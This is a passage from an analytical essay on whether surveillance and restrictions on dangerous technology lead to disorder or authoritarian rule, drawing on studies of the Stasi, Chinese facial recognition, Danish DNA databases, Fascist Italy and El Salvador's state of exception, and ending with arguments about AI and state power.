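3. They predicted each county's density from the average in the rest of its district, and used only the predicted part. This removed the influence of anything peculiar to the county, such as an unusually rebellious town.
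4. They took answers from a long-running household survey that had begun interviewing East Germans in June 1990, and matched people to the county where they had lived in 1989, even if they had since moved.

An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, about 14 informers per 10,000 residents, lowered trust in strangers by about 0.1 of a standard deviation. It also made people more willing to retaliate when wronged and 4.5 percentage points less likely to intend to vote. People from the more heavily watched counties were less interested and less active in politics. Those with jobs earned about €84 a month less. They had also spent about 0.28 fewer years in education, which could explain roughly half of the income difference.

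These effects are modest, but they come from small differences in spying. Lichter and colleagues extrapolate that the Stasi could account for up to about half of the income gap between eastern and western Germany from 1991 to 2010. That estimate is bold because every county had informers, so it requires guessing what East Germany would have been like without them.

The result on trust also depends on which counties are compared. Across all counties, people in places with more informers were slightly more trusting, and the negative effect appears only between neighbouring counties. The Stasi could have recruited more informers in places that were already livelier and more trusting. The paired counties had similar populations and industries in the 1980s, and similar voting and unemployment before the war, which supports the comparison.

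Timing is another difficulty, because the survey first asked about trust in strangers in 2003, more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved. People have been able to read their own files since 1992, so some of the distrust could have come from learning who had informed on them. However, people from the more heavily watched counties were already less interested in politics in the first years after reunification, and turnout there was lower in the 1990 elections, so at least part of the damage came from living under surveillance.

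This is evidence against Bostrom's hope that his panopticon would make people more trusting, although informers, unlike cameras, often betray their friends. Lichter and colleagues expect electronic surveillance to do less harm to trust between people who know each other, but think it could still damage trust in institutions.

### Distrust without disorder

After 1953, East Germany had no uprising on the same scale until 1989. The state gave people no recourse, and about 2.7 million of them, a fifth of the population, left for the West between 1949 and 1961. After the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them, only about 0.1% of the population emigrated each year, and most of the rest adapted to the system. The breakdown argument's fourth premise, that people without recourse settle disputes themselves and sometimes violently, leaves out the possibility of emigrating or adapting.

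Distrust may have helped keep the country quiet. Organising a strike or a rebellion means confiding in people, and any of them might have been an informer. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a society that cannot organise loses ground to the state. East Germany also had plenty of force behind its surveillance, since Soviet troops had put down the 1953 uprising and stayed. The country had lost the trust that is essential to peace according to the breakdown argument, but that argument also requires a weak state, which East Germany did not have.

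Lichter and colleagues did not study crime, so their results don't show whether the more distrustful counties had more fights or thefts. The end of the regime is better evidence. In 1989 huge crowds demonstrated, and protesters later occupied Stasi offices, but there was remarkably little violence. If fear alone had been preventing lost trust from leading to violence, we would expect violence to have broken out then.

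Some violence came later, when mobs attacked the homes of asylum seekers and foreign workers in Hoyerswerda in 1991 and in Rostock in 1992. Lichter and colleagues found weak evidence that heavier spying made people more likely to favour far-left or far-right parties, but this does not link informers to the attacks. Reunification in October 1990 brought West German courts, police and money, so the East German case does not show what happens when people have little trust and the state stays weak for years.

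### What Chinese police bought after protests

Police in China can use facial recognition for some tasks that once required an informer, such as finding out who attended a protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether local unrest led police to buy this technology and whether the technology then reduced unrest. The study combined 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records, which included about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

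When unrest in a Chinese prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it rather than preparing for it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks.

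A prefecture might have both more unrest and more police technology for some other reason, such as rapid growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home or make it harder for police to reach them, and storm damage can make people angry with officials. These effects matter only when people want to protest, so the researchers combined 18 kinds of local weather data with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day, which they took as a sign of people's willingness to protest. They used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Using only this predicted unrest, they found a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 of a standard deviation.

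Weather alone did not predict police purchases, which suggests that storms do not lead police to buy equipment for reasons unrelated to unrest, such as flood damage. But weather alone did not strongly predict unrest either. The method relies heavily on the timing of protests elsewhere, so it is less like a natural experiment than a study based purely on storms would be.

### What the purchases did to later protests

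Police bought the most technology where there was the most unrest, so a simple comparison might suggest that facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest arose in different prefectures under the same conditions, ones that usually led to unrest. Where police had already accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition contracts, these conditions had about a quarter less effect. Where police had also bought many cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without facial recognition made no detectable difference.

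The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not reduce unrest, so the result probably isn't explained by prefectures with modern, capable governments having fewer protests anyway.

The purchases also helped the companies that won the contracts. In the two years after a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police spending after unrest in one Chinese city can fund better surveillance technology for other cities, and eventually for other countries.

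These findings support a version of the reaction argument in which rulers, rather than a frightened public, respond to disorder with more control. The cameras stay up after the protests end, so surveillance grows with unrest but doesn't shrink afterward. But China was already authoritarian, so this is evidence that disorder can deepen authoritarian rule. Testing whether disorder can end a democracy requires cases such as Italy and El Salvador.

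The findings count against the breakdown argument, at least where the state is strong. If more surveillance caused disorder by destroying trust, the prefectures with the most police technology should have become more restless under the same conditions, but they became less restless. A technology that prevents a quarter of protests is useful to China's government, which does not need to stop them all.

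The unrest in the data includes demonstrations, hunger strikes, threats of boycotts and demands for a change of policy, so a fall in unrest does not show that violence fell. If people decide against a hunger strike because the police would recognise them, the country has lost some liberty without any clear gain in safety.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their main analysis leaves out purchases by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the police contracts in Xinjiang, where surveillance is probably heaviest. Their data end in 2020, two years before protests spread to many Chinese cities at once.

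### Missed threats and false alarms

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make those protests central to their case against the idea of a perfect police state. Software that looks for dangerous people gives each person a score, and officials must decide how high a score counts as suspicious. If they lower the threshold, they catch more real opponents but also punish more innocent people, and raising it has the opposite effects.

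False alarms are a severe problem for surveillance software because real threats are rare. Suppose that ten people in a city of a million are plotting against the government, and that the software judges 99% of people correctly. It will probably flag all ten plotters, along with about 10,000 people who have done nothing. If the police investigate everyone flagged, they will waste most of their time and anger thousands of families, but if they ignore most of the alerts, the software may be of little use to them.

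Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they argue that neither better AI nor more processing power can remove this dilemma. If the software made one mistake per 10,000 people, it would flag only about 100 innocent people, and the police could investigate each of them. The choice between the two kinds of error would remain, but it would be much less painful.

Anastasopoulos and Lian are more persuasive about why software might never become that accurate. People who know what it looks for change their behaviour, for instance by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so last year's patterns become a poor guide. Local officials also distort the data. They may hide incidents when Beijing wants stability and exaggerate them when it wants vigilance. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can reliably identify someone whose picture the police already have, but doubt that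 it can reliably pick unknown opponents out of a whole population.

This distinction helps to reconcile their argument with *AI-tocracy*. Recognising people's faces at a small local protest, which can deter them from coming back, is much easier than predicting that people in a dozen cities are about to lose patience.

### Swings between harshness and retreat

Anastasopoulos and Lian predict that authoritarian governments will swing between the two errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Officials tighten control at sensitive moments and sweep up too many people, then loosen control abruptly when the public reacts.

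The main example is China's "zero covid" policy. A phone-based system gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. Some people received red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, after a scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

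That October, banners attacking the surveillance state and the country's "dictator" appeared on a Beijing bridge. In November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, because these carried no forbidden slogans. On December 7, the government announced its biggest relaxation of covid rules since the pandemic began. Political control tightened at the same time, as police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

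This is one of the stronger cases for the breakdown argument. A system of control made mistakes, officials abused it, people had no legal remedy, and unrest followed. But the unrest was mostly peaceful and soon ended, partly because the government gave the protesters much of what they wanted.

The case is weaker as evidence for repeated swings. Lockdowns kept whole cities indoors, so people had reason to be angry even if every health code was correct. The economy was also under strain, and officials said the latest variant was milder. One reversal with several possible causes doesn't establish a cycle, and Anastasopoulos and Lian don't measure how often governments tighten and loosen controls.

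After mass protests in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its rules on covering their hair, but many women went on breaking them. In January 2026, millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Its surveillance had failed to prevent the unrest. Whether a government can suppress the unrest it provokes therefore depends on its armed force as well as its surveillance.

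East Germany suggests that governments that rely on heavy surveillance can also misjudge how secure they are. People who fear informers or cameras pretend to be loyal, and their rulers may believe them. The Stasi helped keep order for decades with one of the densest informer networks in history, yet the regime collapsed within months once large numbers of people saw that others were willing to protest.

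### Cameras and DNA databases in democracies

Surveillance in democracies can be much narrower, covering a car park or people the police have charged with crimes. If partial control generally led to disorder, these measures should have increased crime.

Public cameras seem to reduce some kinds of crime. The UK's College of Policing summarises a review of 76 studies, which found that drug crime was 20% lower, and vehicle and property crime each 14% lower, in places with cameras than in places without them. Cameras had no statistically significant effect on violent crime or disorder. Only three of the studies found a significant increase in crime. Criminals mostly did not move to nearby streets, unlike the traffickers who changed their routes when Mexican mayors cracked down.

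The evidence on DNA databases is stronger, because Denmark expanded its database suddenly. Until 2005 the police could register only people suspected of a few very serious crimes, and only when a DNA profile was essential to an investigation. In May 2005 a new law let them register anyone charged with an offence with a maximum sentence of at least 18 months in prison. By October they were registering almost 40% of the people charged, up from 4%.

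In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø compared people charged shortly before the change with people charged shortly after it. They left out the summer of 2005, when many officers were on holiday and police stations did not yet have enough sampling kits. They estimate that being in the database reduced the chance of a new offence within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%, and that an effect lasted at least three years. The effect was larger for people facing their first charge.

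A database also helps police catch people, and the extra charges could hide some of the fall in crime. Anker and colleagues therefore looked at charges that police brought almost immediately after an offence. The laboratory usually needs up to four weeks to process a sample, so a DNA match cannot explain these charges, and changes in their number reflect changes in how much crime people commit. The researchers used this measure to estimate that a 1% increase in the chance of detection reduced crime by about 2.7% over three years.

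According to the breakdown argument, people react to surveillance by making enough additional attempts to outweigh those that the authorities stop. In Denmark, they made fewer attempts. Young people in the database were also more likely to enrol in education, and older ones were more likely to have a job. Stasi surveillance had the opposite effect on East Germans' education and employment.

The purpose of the surveillance probably explains much of the difference. A registered Dane could avoid trouble by not committing crimes, and could defend himself in court if the police wrongly accused him. An East German might lose a university place because of a remark to a friend. Danish registration also affected only people the police had charged.

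The result justifies only limited optimism about preventing catastrophic attacks. Burglars can weigh the risk of being caught, but some of the people Bostrom worries about would attack even if they were certain to be caught. Denmark also started with high trust and reliable courts, so the same database might have different effects if it were run by a police force that people feared.

### Losing liberty without losing order

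Even the Danish database takes away some liberty, since it holds profiles of people who have not been convicted. Doleac, one of the three researchers on the Danish study, argued in an article for Brookings that the loss of privacy is very small compared with that from cameras or GPS monitoring. Doleac describes a DNA profile as just a string of numbers that identifies a person and contains no sensitive genetic information. That is a reasonable defence of the profile, but it depends on the police following rules about what they do with the DNA sample it came from.

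Such rules often fail. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems for surveillance and policing, including American number-plate readers, British facial recognition vans and the platform that Chinese authorities use in Xinjiang. They found that democracies and dictatorships shared many of the features that make abuse possible, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to differ greatly. Governments reused administrative records for policing, the law left gaps, and operators did not properly carry out the human checks meant to prevent mistakes.

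Splitting a surveillance system among many organisations did not necessarily make it safer. Sania and colleagues found that a centralised system can escape oversight because it answers only to the executive or the military, while a fragmented one can escape it because each organisation can blame another. This is a problem for proposals like Bostrom's that rely on dividing control among several independent bodies, since dividing power helps only if someone remains responsible for the result.

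Six systems are too few to show how common these problems are, and Sania and colleagues chose them partly because enough public information was available. They also compared authoritarian practices, which a country can have while still holding free elections. For example, Britain and China both use facial recognition in the street, but this does not make Britain like China.

But it does mean that low crime and fair elections are not enough to show that surveillance is harmless. A number-plate database might reduce car theft and leave most people's trust in the police unchanged, while officers follow the members of a small group everywhere. Klaus Traube lost his privacy and his job while West Germany remained orderly and democratic. Proponents of the control argument are right to count such losses, even where they do not lead to tyranny. Proponents of the breakdown argument can easily miss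 them, because the people who suffer them may be too few or too frightened to cause any disorder.

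## Authoritarian turns after disorder in Italy and El Salvador

Italy after the First World War and El Salvador before its recent crackdown on gangs held free elections, unlike China, so they are better tests of the reaction argument. Neither case began with a restriction on a dangerous technology, so they can show whether disorder leads to authoritarian rule, but not whether restrictions lead to disorder.

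### Strikes, squads and the March on Rome

Italy won the First World War but came out of it in a severe recession, with more than half a million soldiers dead. In April 1919 the Socialist Party, which had opposed the war, led a general strike to demand that the army send its men home. Strikes spread through the countryside, and peasants in Lazio and the south occupied land, sometimes led by veterans. In September 1920 workers took over factories all over the country. By then revolutionaries controlled the Socialist Party, and their programme was "to do as in Russia".

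The Socialists were also winning elections. They took 32% of the national vote in 1919, double their previous share, and in late 1920 the number of town councils they controlled rose from 300 to 2,100. Many of the new councils planned to raise taxes and to have local authorities settle labour disputes. Benito Mussolini's Fascist movement, founded in March 1919, won no seats in that year's election and nearly collapsed.

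Landowners revived the Fascist movement. Their associations paid for Fascist squads, which drove out from the cities to attack and kill Socialists and union members, sometimes with weapons from army depots. In Bologna in November 1920, Fascists provoked violence after a Socialist election victory and killed ten Socialists. The government's prefect then dissolved the elected council. Squads used the same method elsewhere. One historian recorded 2,561 episodes of political violence up to October 1922, of which Fascists committed 2,120.

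In 1921 the prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, included the Fascists in his electoral alliance, hoping to defeat the Socialists. In October 1922 about 25,000 Fascists marched on Rome. Luigi Facta, who was by then prime minister, wanted to send troops to stop them, but the king refused and asked Mussolini to form a government. Mussolini changed the electoral law in his favour, and Fascist lists won more than 65% of the vote in 1924. The Socialist leader Giacomo Matteotti spoke in parliament to denounce the intimidation and fraud in the election, and Fascists murdered him. Mussolini soon outlawed every other party.

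### Using the war dead to measure the red scare

Historians have long disagreed about whether fear of socialism caused the rise of Fascism. Comparing towns does not settle the question, because a town with many Socialists has fewer potential Fascist supporters. In *War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism*, Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues (2022) used military records to avoid this problem.

1. They counted the foot soldiers from each of 5,775 municipalities who had died in the war, as a share of the male population.
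2. They compared places within the same province and allowed for the regiments in which the men had served. What remained was mostly luck. Places with more deaths had not differed before the war on any of 16 measures, including crime, literacy, strikes and the Socialist vote.
3. They showed that more deaths led to more votes for the anti-war Socialists in 1919. With no such deaths, the party's share would have been about 6.5 percentage points lower.
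4. They took only the part of the Socialist vote that the deaths predicted, and checked whether Fascism later grew stronger where that part was larger.

A rise of one standard deviation in the predicted Socialist vote increased Fascist violence by about 0.4 to 0.5 of a standard deviation, and raised the chance of a local Fascist branch by a similar amount. On these estimates, the growth in the Socialist vote between 1913 and 1919 could account for most of the Fascist violence and about half of the branches. But the estimates are imprecise. With the fullest set of controls, the data are consistent with an effect on violence anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 of a standard deviation.

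The effect on votes was smaller. The Socialist surge explains 1.3 of the 5.1 percentage points that the Fascists won in 1921, and 8 of the 61.9 points they averaged in these municipalities in 1924. Acemoglu and colleagues say in their introduction that the red scare accounts for about a quarter of the Fascists' gains by 1924, but the share in their results is closer to an eighth.

Heavy war losses do not seem to have helped the Fascists directly by making towns more nationalist or leaving them with more embittered veterans. Places with more deaths did not vote more for the Nationalist Party or build more war memorials. Heavy losses also did not lead to more Fascism where the Socialists were weak, which is hard to explain if grief or nationalism caused the Fascists' gains.

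Most of the new Fascist voters had probably not been Socialists. The Socialists lost about 780,000 votes between 1919 and 1924, so even if all of those voters had switched, they would have supplied only 17% of the Fascists' 4.67 million votes. Many of them probably stayed at home out of fear instead. The Catholic Popular Party and the traditional right together lost 2.16 million votes, and young people voting for the first time may have supplied many of the rest. The swing towards Fascism in 1921 was stronger where landowners had an association. In February 1921, the prefect of Pavia reported that landowners were funding the Fascists in exchange for protection against peasant strikes.

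### Disorder and the fear of it

Acemoglu and colleagues measured a reaction to the Socialist threat rather than to disorder. Where war deaths had raised the Socialist vote, the party was much more likely to win the town council in 1920, but farm strikes were no more common than elsewhere. Fascism therefore grew in places where the Socialists had gained power lawfully, whether or not those places had become more disorderly. Landowners there stood to lose money and control of the council, so they paid for violence.

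Strikes may still have mattered. The estimate of their effect is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one, and a comparison between towns cannot detect a fear that the whole country shared. For example, a landowner in a quiet district could read about the factory occupations in the newspaper.

The order of events is a bigger problem for the reaction argument. The strikes peaked in September 1920, and the squads began their campaign in earnest that autumn. By the time Mussolini took office, his own followers were causing most of the disorder he promised to end. The argument therefore fits the early period, when strikes and land occupations alarmed property owners, but the later violence was part of a seizure of power.

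### Gangs and secret deals in El Salvador

El Salvador had far more disorder than Italy. Two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, controlled neighbourhoods across the country, extorted money from residents and killed people who refused to pay. Murders peaked at 6,656 in 2015, according to El Salvador INFO's *El Salvador Homicide Rate in 2025*. The 2025 rate below is the government's figure, reported in Bangkok Post's *War on gangs has lowered homicide rate, govt says* (2026).

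| Year | Murders per 100,000 people | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 71.2 | Gangs at war with each other |
| 2012 | 42.1 | Truce between the gangs, with government help |
| 2015 | 103.0 | Peak, after the truce had collapsed |
| 2019 | 35.8 | Nayib Bukele becomes president |
| 2021 | 18.1 | Last full year before the state of exception |
| 2023 | 2.4 | Mass detention |
| 2025 | 1.3 | Mass detention |

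In 2012 El Salvador's government moved gang leaders to more comfortable prisons as part of a truce, and murders fell by about 40% in a year. After the truce failed, murders more than doubled. Gang leaders evidently controlled much of the killing, which gave every later government a reason to bargain with them.

Bukele's government appears to have done so. In December 2021 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two of his officials, accusing them of offering gangs money and prison privileges in return for political support and fewer murders. Bukele denies making any deal. A secret truce would help explain why murders had already halved between 2019 and 2021.

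Gangs killed 87 people from 25 to 27 March 2022, according to *Análisis de personas fallecidas* (2024), a report from the Salvadoran legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario. They killed 62 of them within a few hours (ABC News' *El Salvador closes 2024 with a record low number of homicides*). The Salvadoran news site El Faro later published recordings in which one of the officials under US sanctions linked the killings to the collapse of the deal. If that account is right, the government's bargaining helped bring about the emergency.

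### The state of exception

On 27 March 2022 El Salvador's legislature declared a 30-day state of exception. It suspended the right to a lawyer on arrest and the right to know the reason for the arrest, and let the police hold people for 15 days, instead of three, before taking them to a judge. The legislature has renewed it every month since. The 57th extension runs until 27 December 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026).

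By September 2026 the authorities had detained at least 93,162 people, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). Human Rights Watch calculates in *World Report 2026; El Salvador* that 1.9% of the population was in detention. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; El Salvador 2025* gives a slightly lower rate of 1,650 per 100,000 people (1.65%), which is still more than double that of any other country.

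Few of the detainees have had a trial. In October 2026 the attorney general reported just over 10,500 convictions, 244 acquittals and 10 dismissed cases, according to La Nación's *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos*. The title's figure of 90% held without trial seems to include about 8,000 people the government has released. If their cases are closed, the share still awaiting trial is nearer 80%. A 2025 law lets the state hold people accused of belonging to criminal organisations for up to five years before trial. Penalties have also become harsher. By November 2026, courts had sentenced at least 14 people to life in prison under reforms that took effect in April, according to Rivera (2026), *Los rostros de las primeras condenas a cadena perpetua en El Salvador*.

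Officials call the released detainees a "margin of error", which would be about 9% of all arrests. Socorro Jurídico believes a third of the detainees, roughly 31,000 people, are innocent. In October Bukele said he was considering early release for some 5,000 "occasional" collaborators. Human rights groups object that gangs forced many people to cooperate, and that a government commission rather than a court would choose whom to free.

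### How far to trust the figures

El Salvador's official murder rate was down to 0.90 per 100,000 in July 2026, according to *El Salvador Records Lowest Homicide Rate in Its Modern History* (2026), a report on El Salvador in English, a site sympathetic to the government. Since 2019 the count has excluded suspected gang members killed in clashes with the security forces and bodies found in mass graves. These exclusions have a limited effect on the rate. Another page from El Salvador INFO adds 38 such deaths to the total for 2023, which raises that year's rate from 2.4 to 3.0.

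Deaths in custody are a more serious omission. Human rights groups had recorded 570 by September 2026, and they say most of the bodies showed signs of violence. In April, Socorro Jurídico attributed 30% of the deaths to violence and 32% to lack of medical care (El Salvador Now, 2026). Both statements could be true, since guards may beat a prisoner who later dies of an untreated illness. *Régimen de excepción de Bukele* (Buitrago, 2026) reports Socorro Jurídico's view that 94% of the dead had no gang ties and that the true death toll may exceed 1,000. Those claims are hard to check because the group relies heavily on complaints from families. Another organisation, Cristosal, had counted 265 deaths by July 2024 (El Salvador Now, 2025).

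The 570 deaths come to about 127 a year, more than the 82 murders the government counted in 2025. Even if all of them were murders, adding that yearly average to the 2025 count would raise the murder rate only to about 3.3, compared with 18.1 in 2021. So the fall in killings is real, with roughly a thousand fewer murders a year than before the state of exception. But the state has also inflicted a good deal of violence. *El Salvador en la encrucijada* (SáCouto, Martin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's conduct may amount to crimes against humanity. *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (Mateos, 2026) reports that Amnesty International made the same accusation in July 2026.

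It is harder to say how much the mass arrests reduced the homicide rate. More than four-fifths of the fall from the 2015 peak came before March 2022, and a secret deal may have caused some of it. But the rate then fell by another 93% in four years, and gangs lost the neighbourhoods they had ruled, which earlier truces had not achieved.

### How Bukele removed the limits on his power

El Salvador's constitution did not allow a president to serve two terms in a row. Bukele got round this in stages.

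1. In February 2020 he entered the legislature with armed soldiers to press it to approve a loan for his security plan.
2. In May 2021 his party, which had just won a large majority, dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional court.
3. In September 2021 the replacement judges ruled that he could stand again.
4. In February 2024 he won a second term with about 85% of the vote.
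5. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits altogether and lengthened the term from five years to six.

The first three steps came before the killings of March 2022, while the murder rate was falling, so the killings cannot have caused them. A defender of the reaction argument could answer that voters gave Bukele his majority in 2021 because they had lived through years of gang violence and he seemed to be ending it. Disgust with the older parties' corruption also helped him, and nobody has separated the two motives as Acemoglu and colleagues separated the Socialist threat from other causes.

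The state of exception greatly strengthened Bukele's position. He remains very popular, and only three of the 60 legislators belong to the opposition. Analysts also accuse the government of using the emergency to silence critics. Salvadorans can still vote, and might well choose him again in a fair contest, but they have lost most of the institutions that could stop him if they changed their minds.

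### The steps from disorder to authoritarian rule

Demand for safety was much stronger in El Salvador than in Italy. A Salvadoran shopkeeper who had paid a gang every week could see what the arrests had changed. In Italy, the Fascists won only about 5% of the vote in 1921, after two years of unrest, and gained a majority only once they controlled the government. People who feared socialism gave them money and joined them well before many voted for them.

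Support from people who already held power mattered more in Italy than in El Salvador. Landowners paid for the Fascist squads, officers let them have weapons, Giolitti made them respectable, and the king did not use the army against them. Each seems to have expected to use the Fascists against the Socialists and keep control afterwards. Bukele needed fewer such allies because his own party won control of the legislature, but he still needed the army and police to obey him.

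The last step is keeping the emergency powers. El Salvador's legislators could end the emergency at any monthly vote, but they treat both success and failure against crime as reasons to renew it. In September 2026, when murders were at a record low, the decree cited drug trafficking and attempts to recruit young people into gangs. If the emergency ended, the government would also have to decide what to do with tens of thousands of people who have never had a trial. Some are dangerous, and others could seek compensation or testify against their jailers, so officials have more to lose from ending the emergency the longer the detentions continue.

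Mussolini absorbed the Fascist squads into the state and rewrote the electoral law without needing an emergency decree. The law passed with votes from Catholic deputies who defied their leaders.

### Terrorism and emergency powers in other countries

Italy and El Salvador may be misleading examples, because people remember the democracies that fell better than those that survived. Studies of many countries suggest that violence usually does limited political damage. *Does Terrorism Threaten Human Rights?* (Dreher, Gassebner and Siemers 2010) examined 111 countries from the 1970s to 2002 and found that terrorism made governments somewhat more likely to torture, to imprison opponents and to kill without trial. It had no detectable effect on a separate group of rights that includes voting and free speech.

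Formal emergencies look more dangerous to democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2021), a study of 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This does not show that the emergencies caused the decline, since a leader who already wants more power has a reason to declare one, and a serious crisis can weaken a democracy with or without a decree.

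Governments sometimes give up some or all of their emergency powers. France declared a state of emergency after terrorists killed 130 people in November 2015, extended it six times and ended it two years later. But a new law made milder versions of several powers permanent, including one that lets officials confine a suspect to a particular town without a criminal conviction. This lasting loss of some liberty fits the ratchet that Helbing described, but French voters and courts kept their power over the government.

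### Disorder without an authoritarian turn

Italian democracy survived a later period of political violence. In the 1970s and early 1980s, far-left and far-right terrorists killed hundreds of people, and in 1978 the Red Brigades kidnapped and murdered Aldo Moro, a former prime minister. Parliament passed harsher laws, but elections continued and the courts tried the terrorists. This time the main parties, including the Communists, defended the constitution, and nobody in Giolitti's position invited an armed movement into government.

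Colombia is the closest comparison with El Salvador. Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002, when Colombia had one of the highest murder rates in the world, and grew very popular as violence fell. His supporters changed the constitution so that he could serve a second term. They then sought a referendum to allow a third, but the Constitutional Court blocked it in 2010, and Uribe left office. In El Salvador, Bukele replaced the constitutional judges before they could make such a ruling.

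In Ecuador, President Daniel Noboa declared an "internal armed conflict" with gangs in January 2024 and sent soldiers into the streets and prisons. The murder rate nonetheless reached a new high in 2025, according to InSight Crime, which researches organised crime in Latin America. That November, despite the record violence, voters rejected Noboa's plans to allow foreign military bases and to write a new constitution.

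Haiti also had a record murder rate in 2025, but no ruler there could impose order. Gunmen assassinated President Jovenel Moïse in 2021, the country then went years without an elected president or parliament, and gangs took over most of the capital. Many Haitians would presumably welcome a strongman's protection, but a strongman would need police willing to make arrests, prisons that can hold the people arrested, and soldiers who outnumber the gangs. Haiti's state had too few of all three. Disorder has therefore led to more disorder, in which gang leaders may tyrannise neighbourhoods but do not govern the country.

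Breakdown can therefore lead to tyranny, but only where some state or armed movement is still strong enough to impose order. Italy had an intact army and well-funded squads, and El Salvador had police, soldiers and enough money to build an enormous prison. This limits the reaction argument, because the states most likely to collapse are often the least able to become effective dictatorships. A government that builds up its police and surveillance to enforce a ban on a dangerous technology makes lasting disorder less likely, but if disorder comes anyway, for whatever reason, the next strongman will inherit far more powerful tools of control than Mussolini had.

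## Limits on access to AI models that can hack

A government could avoid building such tools of control by leaving a dangerous technology unrestricted. According to the diffusion argument, that leads to disorder, because the technology strengthens private individuals and groups faster than it strengthens the state. In 2026, whether to restrict access became a practical question for AI models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The American company Anthropic withheld one such model from the public, and the US government then forced a later one offline for nearly three weeks.

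### Glasses that see through walls

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond applied the diffusion argument to AI in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a three-essay series from the Foundation for American Innovation. He imagines that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothing, even in old photographs. A wearer might notice a friend's cancer early, but nobody would have any privacy. Hammond sees three ways for society to respond.

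- **Culture:** people embrace nudism and stop expecting privacy.
- **Adaptation:** people wear lead underwear and rebuild their homes with impenetrable walls.
- **Enforcement:** the state bans or tightly regulates the glasses, and builds an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect them and punish violators.

He doubts that everyone would agree not to use the glasses, because each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do. The glasses stand for AI, which can already work out people's positions in a room from disturbances in the Wi-Fi signal.

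Hammond thinks Americans responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001 in all three ways, by fortifying airports, giving the state new surveillance powers and getting used to the security checks. He believes they overreacted, and notes that the measures stayed in place and that officials used some of them against domestic threats. His version of the diffusion argument therefore leads into the reaction argument. He warns that if tools for attack spread faster than defences, releasing every powerful model openly could bring about the surveillance state that supporters of open release most fear. He would rather speed up defensive AI than pause AI development.

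The second Foundation for American Innovation essay explains why liberal states might weaken. Constitutional rights limit what a government may do with AI, while companies face fewer limits and adopt it faster, so the government loses ground to the rest of society. Hammond expects governments to be "tempted to clamp down in a totalitarian fashion" once they realise that AI threatens their sovereignty.

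The third Foundation for American Innovation essay describes what might happen if the US government hardly changes. AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and people buy security from gated communities and private cities. These places work like airports, where travellers accept searches they would resent in the street. By the 2040s the United States is close to a failed state, with pockets of order that private organisations run and monitor. People in this scenario live with both a weak government and heavy surveillance.

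Hammond's main historical evidence is the printing press, which he thinks helped to cause the English Civil War by spreading dissent. The press was about two centuries old by then, so he has to explain the timing by a surge in the number of printed books. This is weak evidence for a forecast about AI, because it is a single case and the war had many causes.

Hammond's example of glasses that see through walls is also a misleading comparison for hacking, because the glasses don't help anyone repair the wall. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief exploit it, but it can equally help the bank fix it before that happens. Adaptation therefore has a better chance against hacking than against the glasses, provided that defenders get the model first.

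### The despotic and the absent Leviathan

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) develop Hammond's earlier argument in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They argue that AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks could push a country out of the narrow corridor on either side.

One danger is a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to watch and control its citizens. Bullock and colleagues illustrate it with a 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police usually overlook this when people do it, but the regulator could see that every car was doing it and made Tesla stop. Cheap monitoring could bring the same perfect enforcement to everything people do, even though lawmakers assumed that officials would use some discretion. If AI also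 replaces many officials, a few people at the top could control the whole administration.

The opposite risk is an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. A state could become this weak if private groups adopt AI faster than it does. They could hide their money and identities behind structures too complex for officials to follow, and malicious groups could manipulate elections or coordinate insurgencies.

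Bullock and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- encryption methods that let officials analyse data without reading it, with exceptions only in defined circumstances;
- research into how AI systems reach their decisions, so that people can inspect them;
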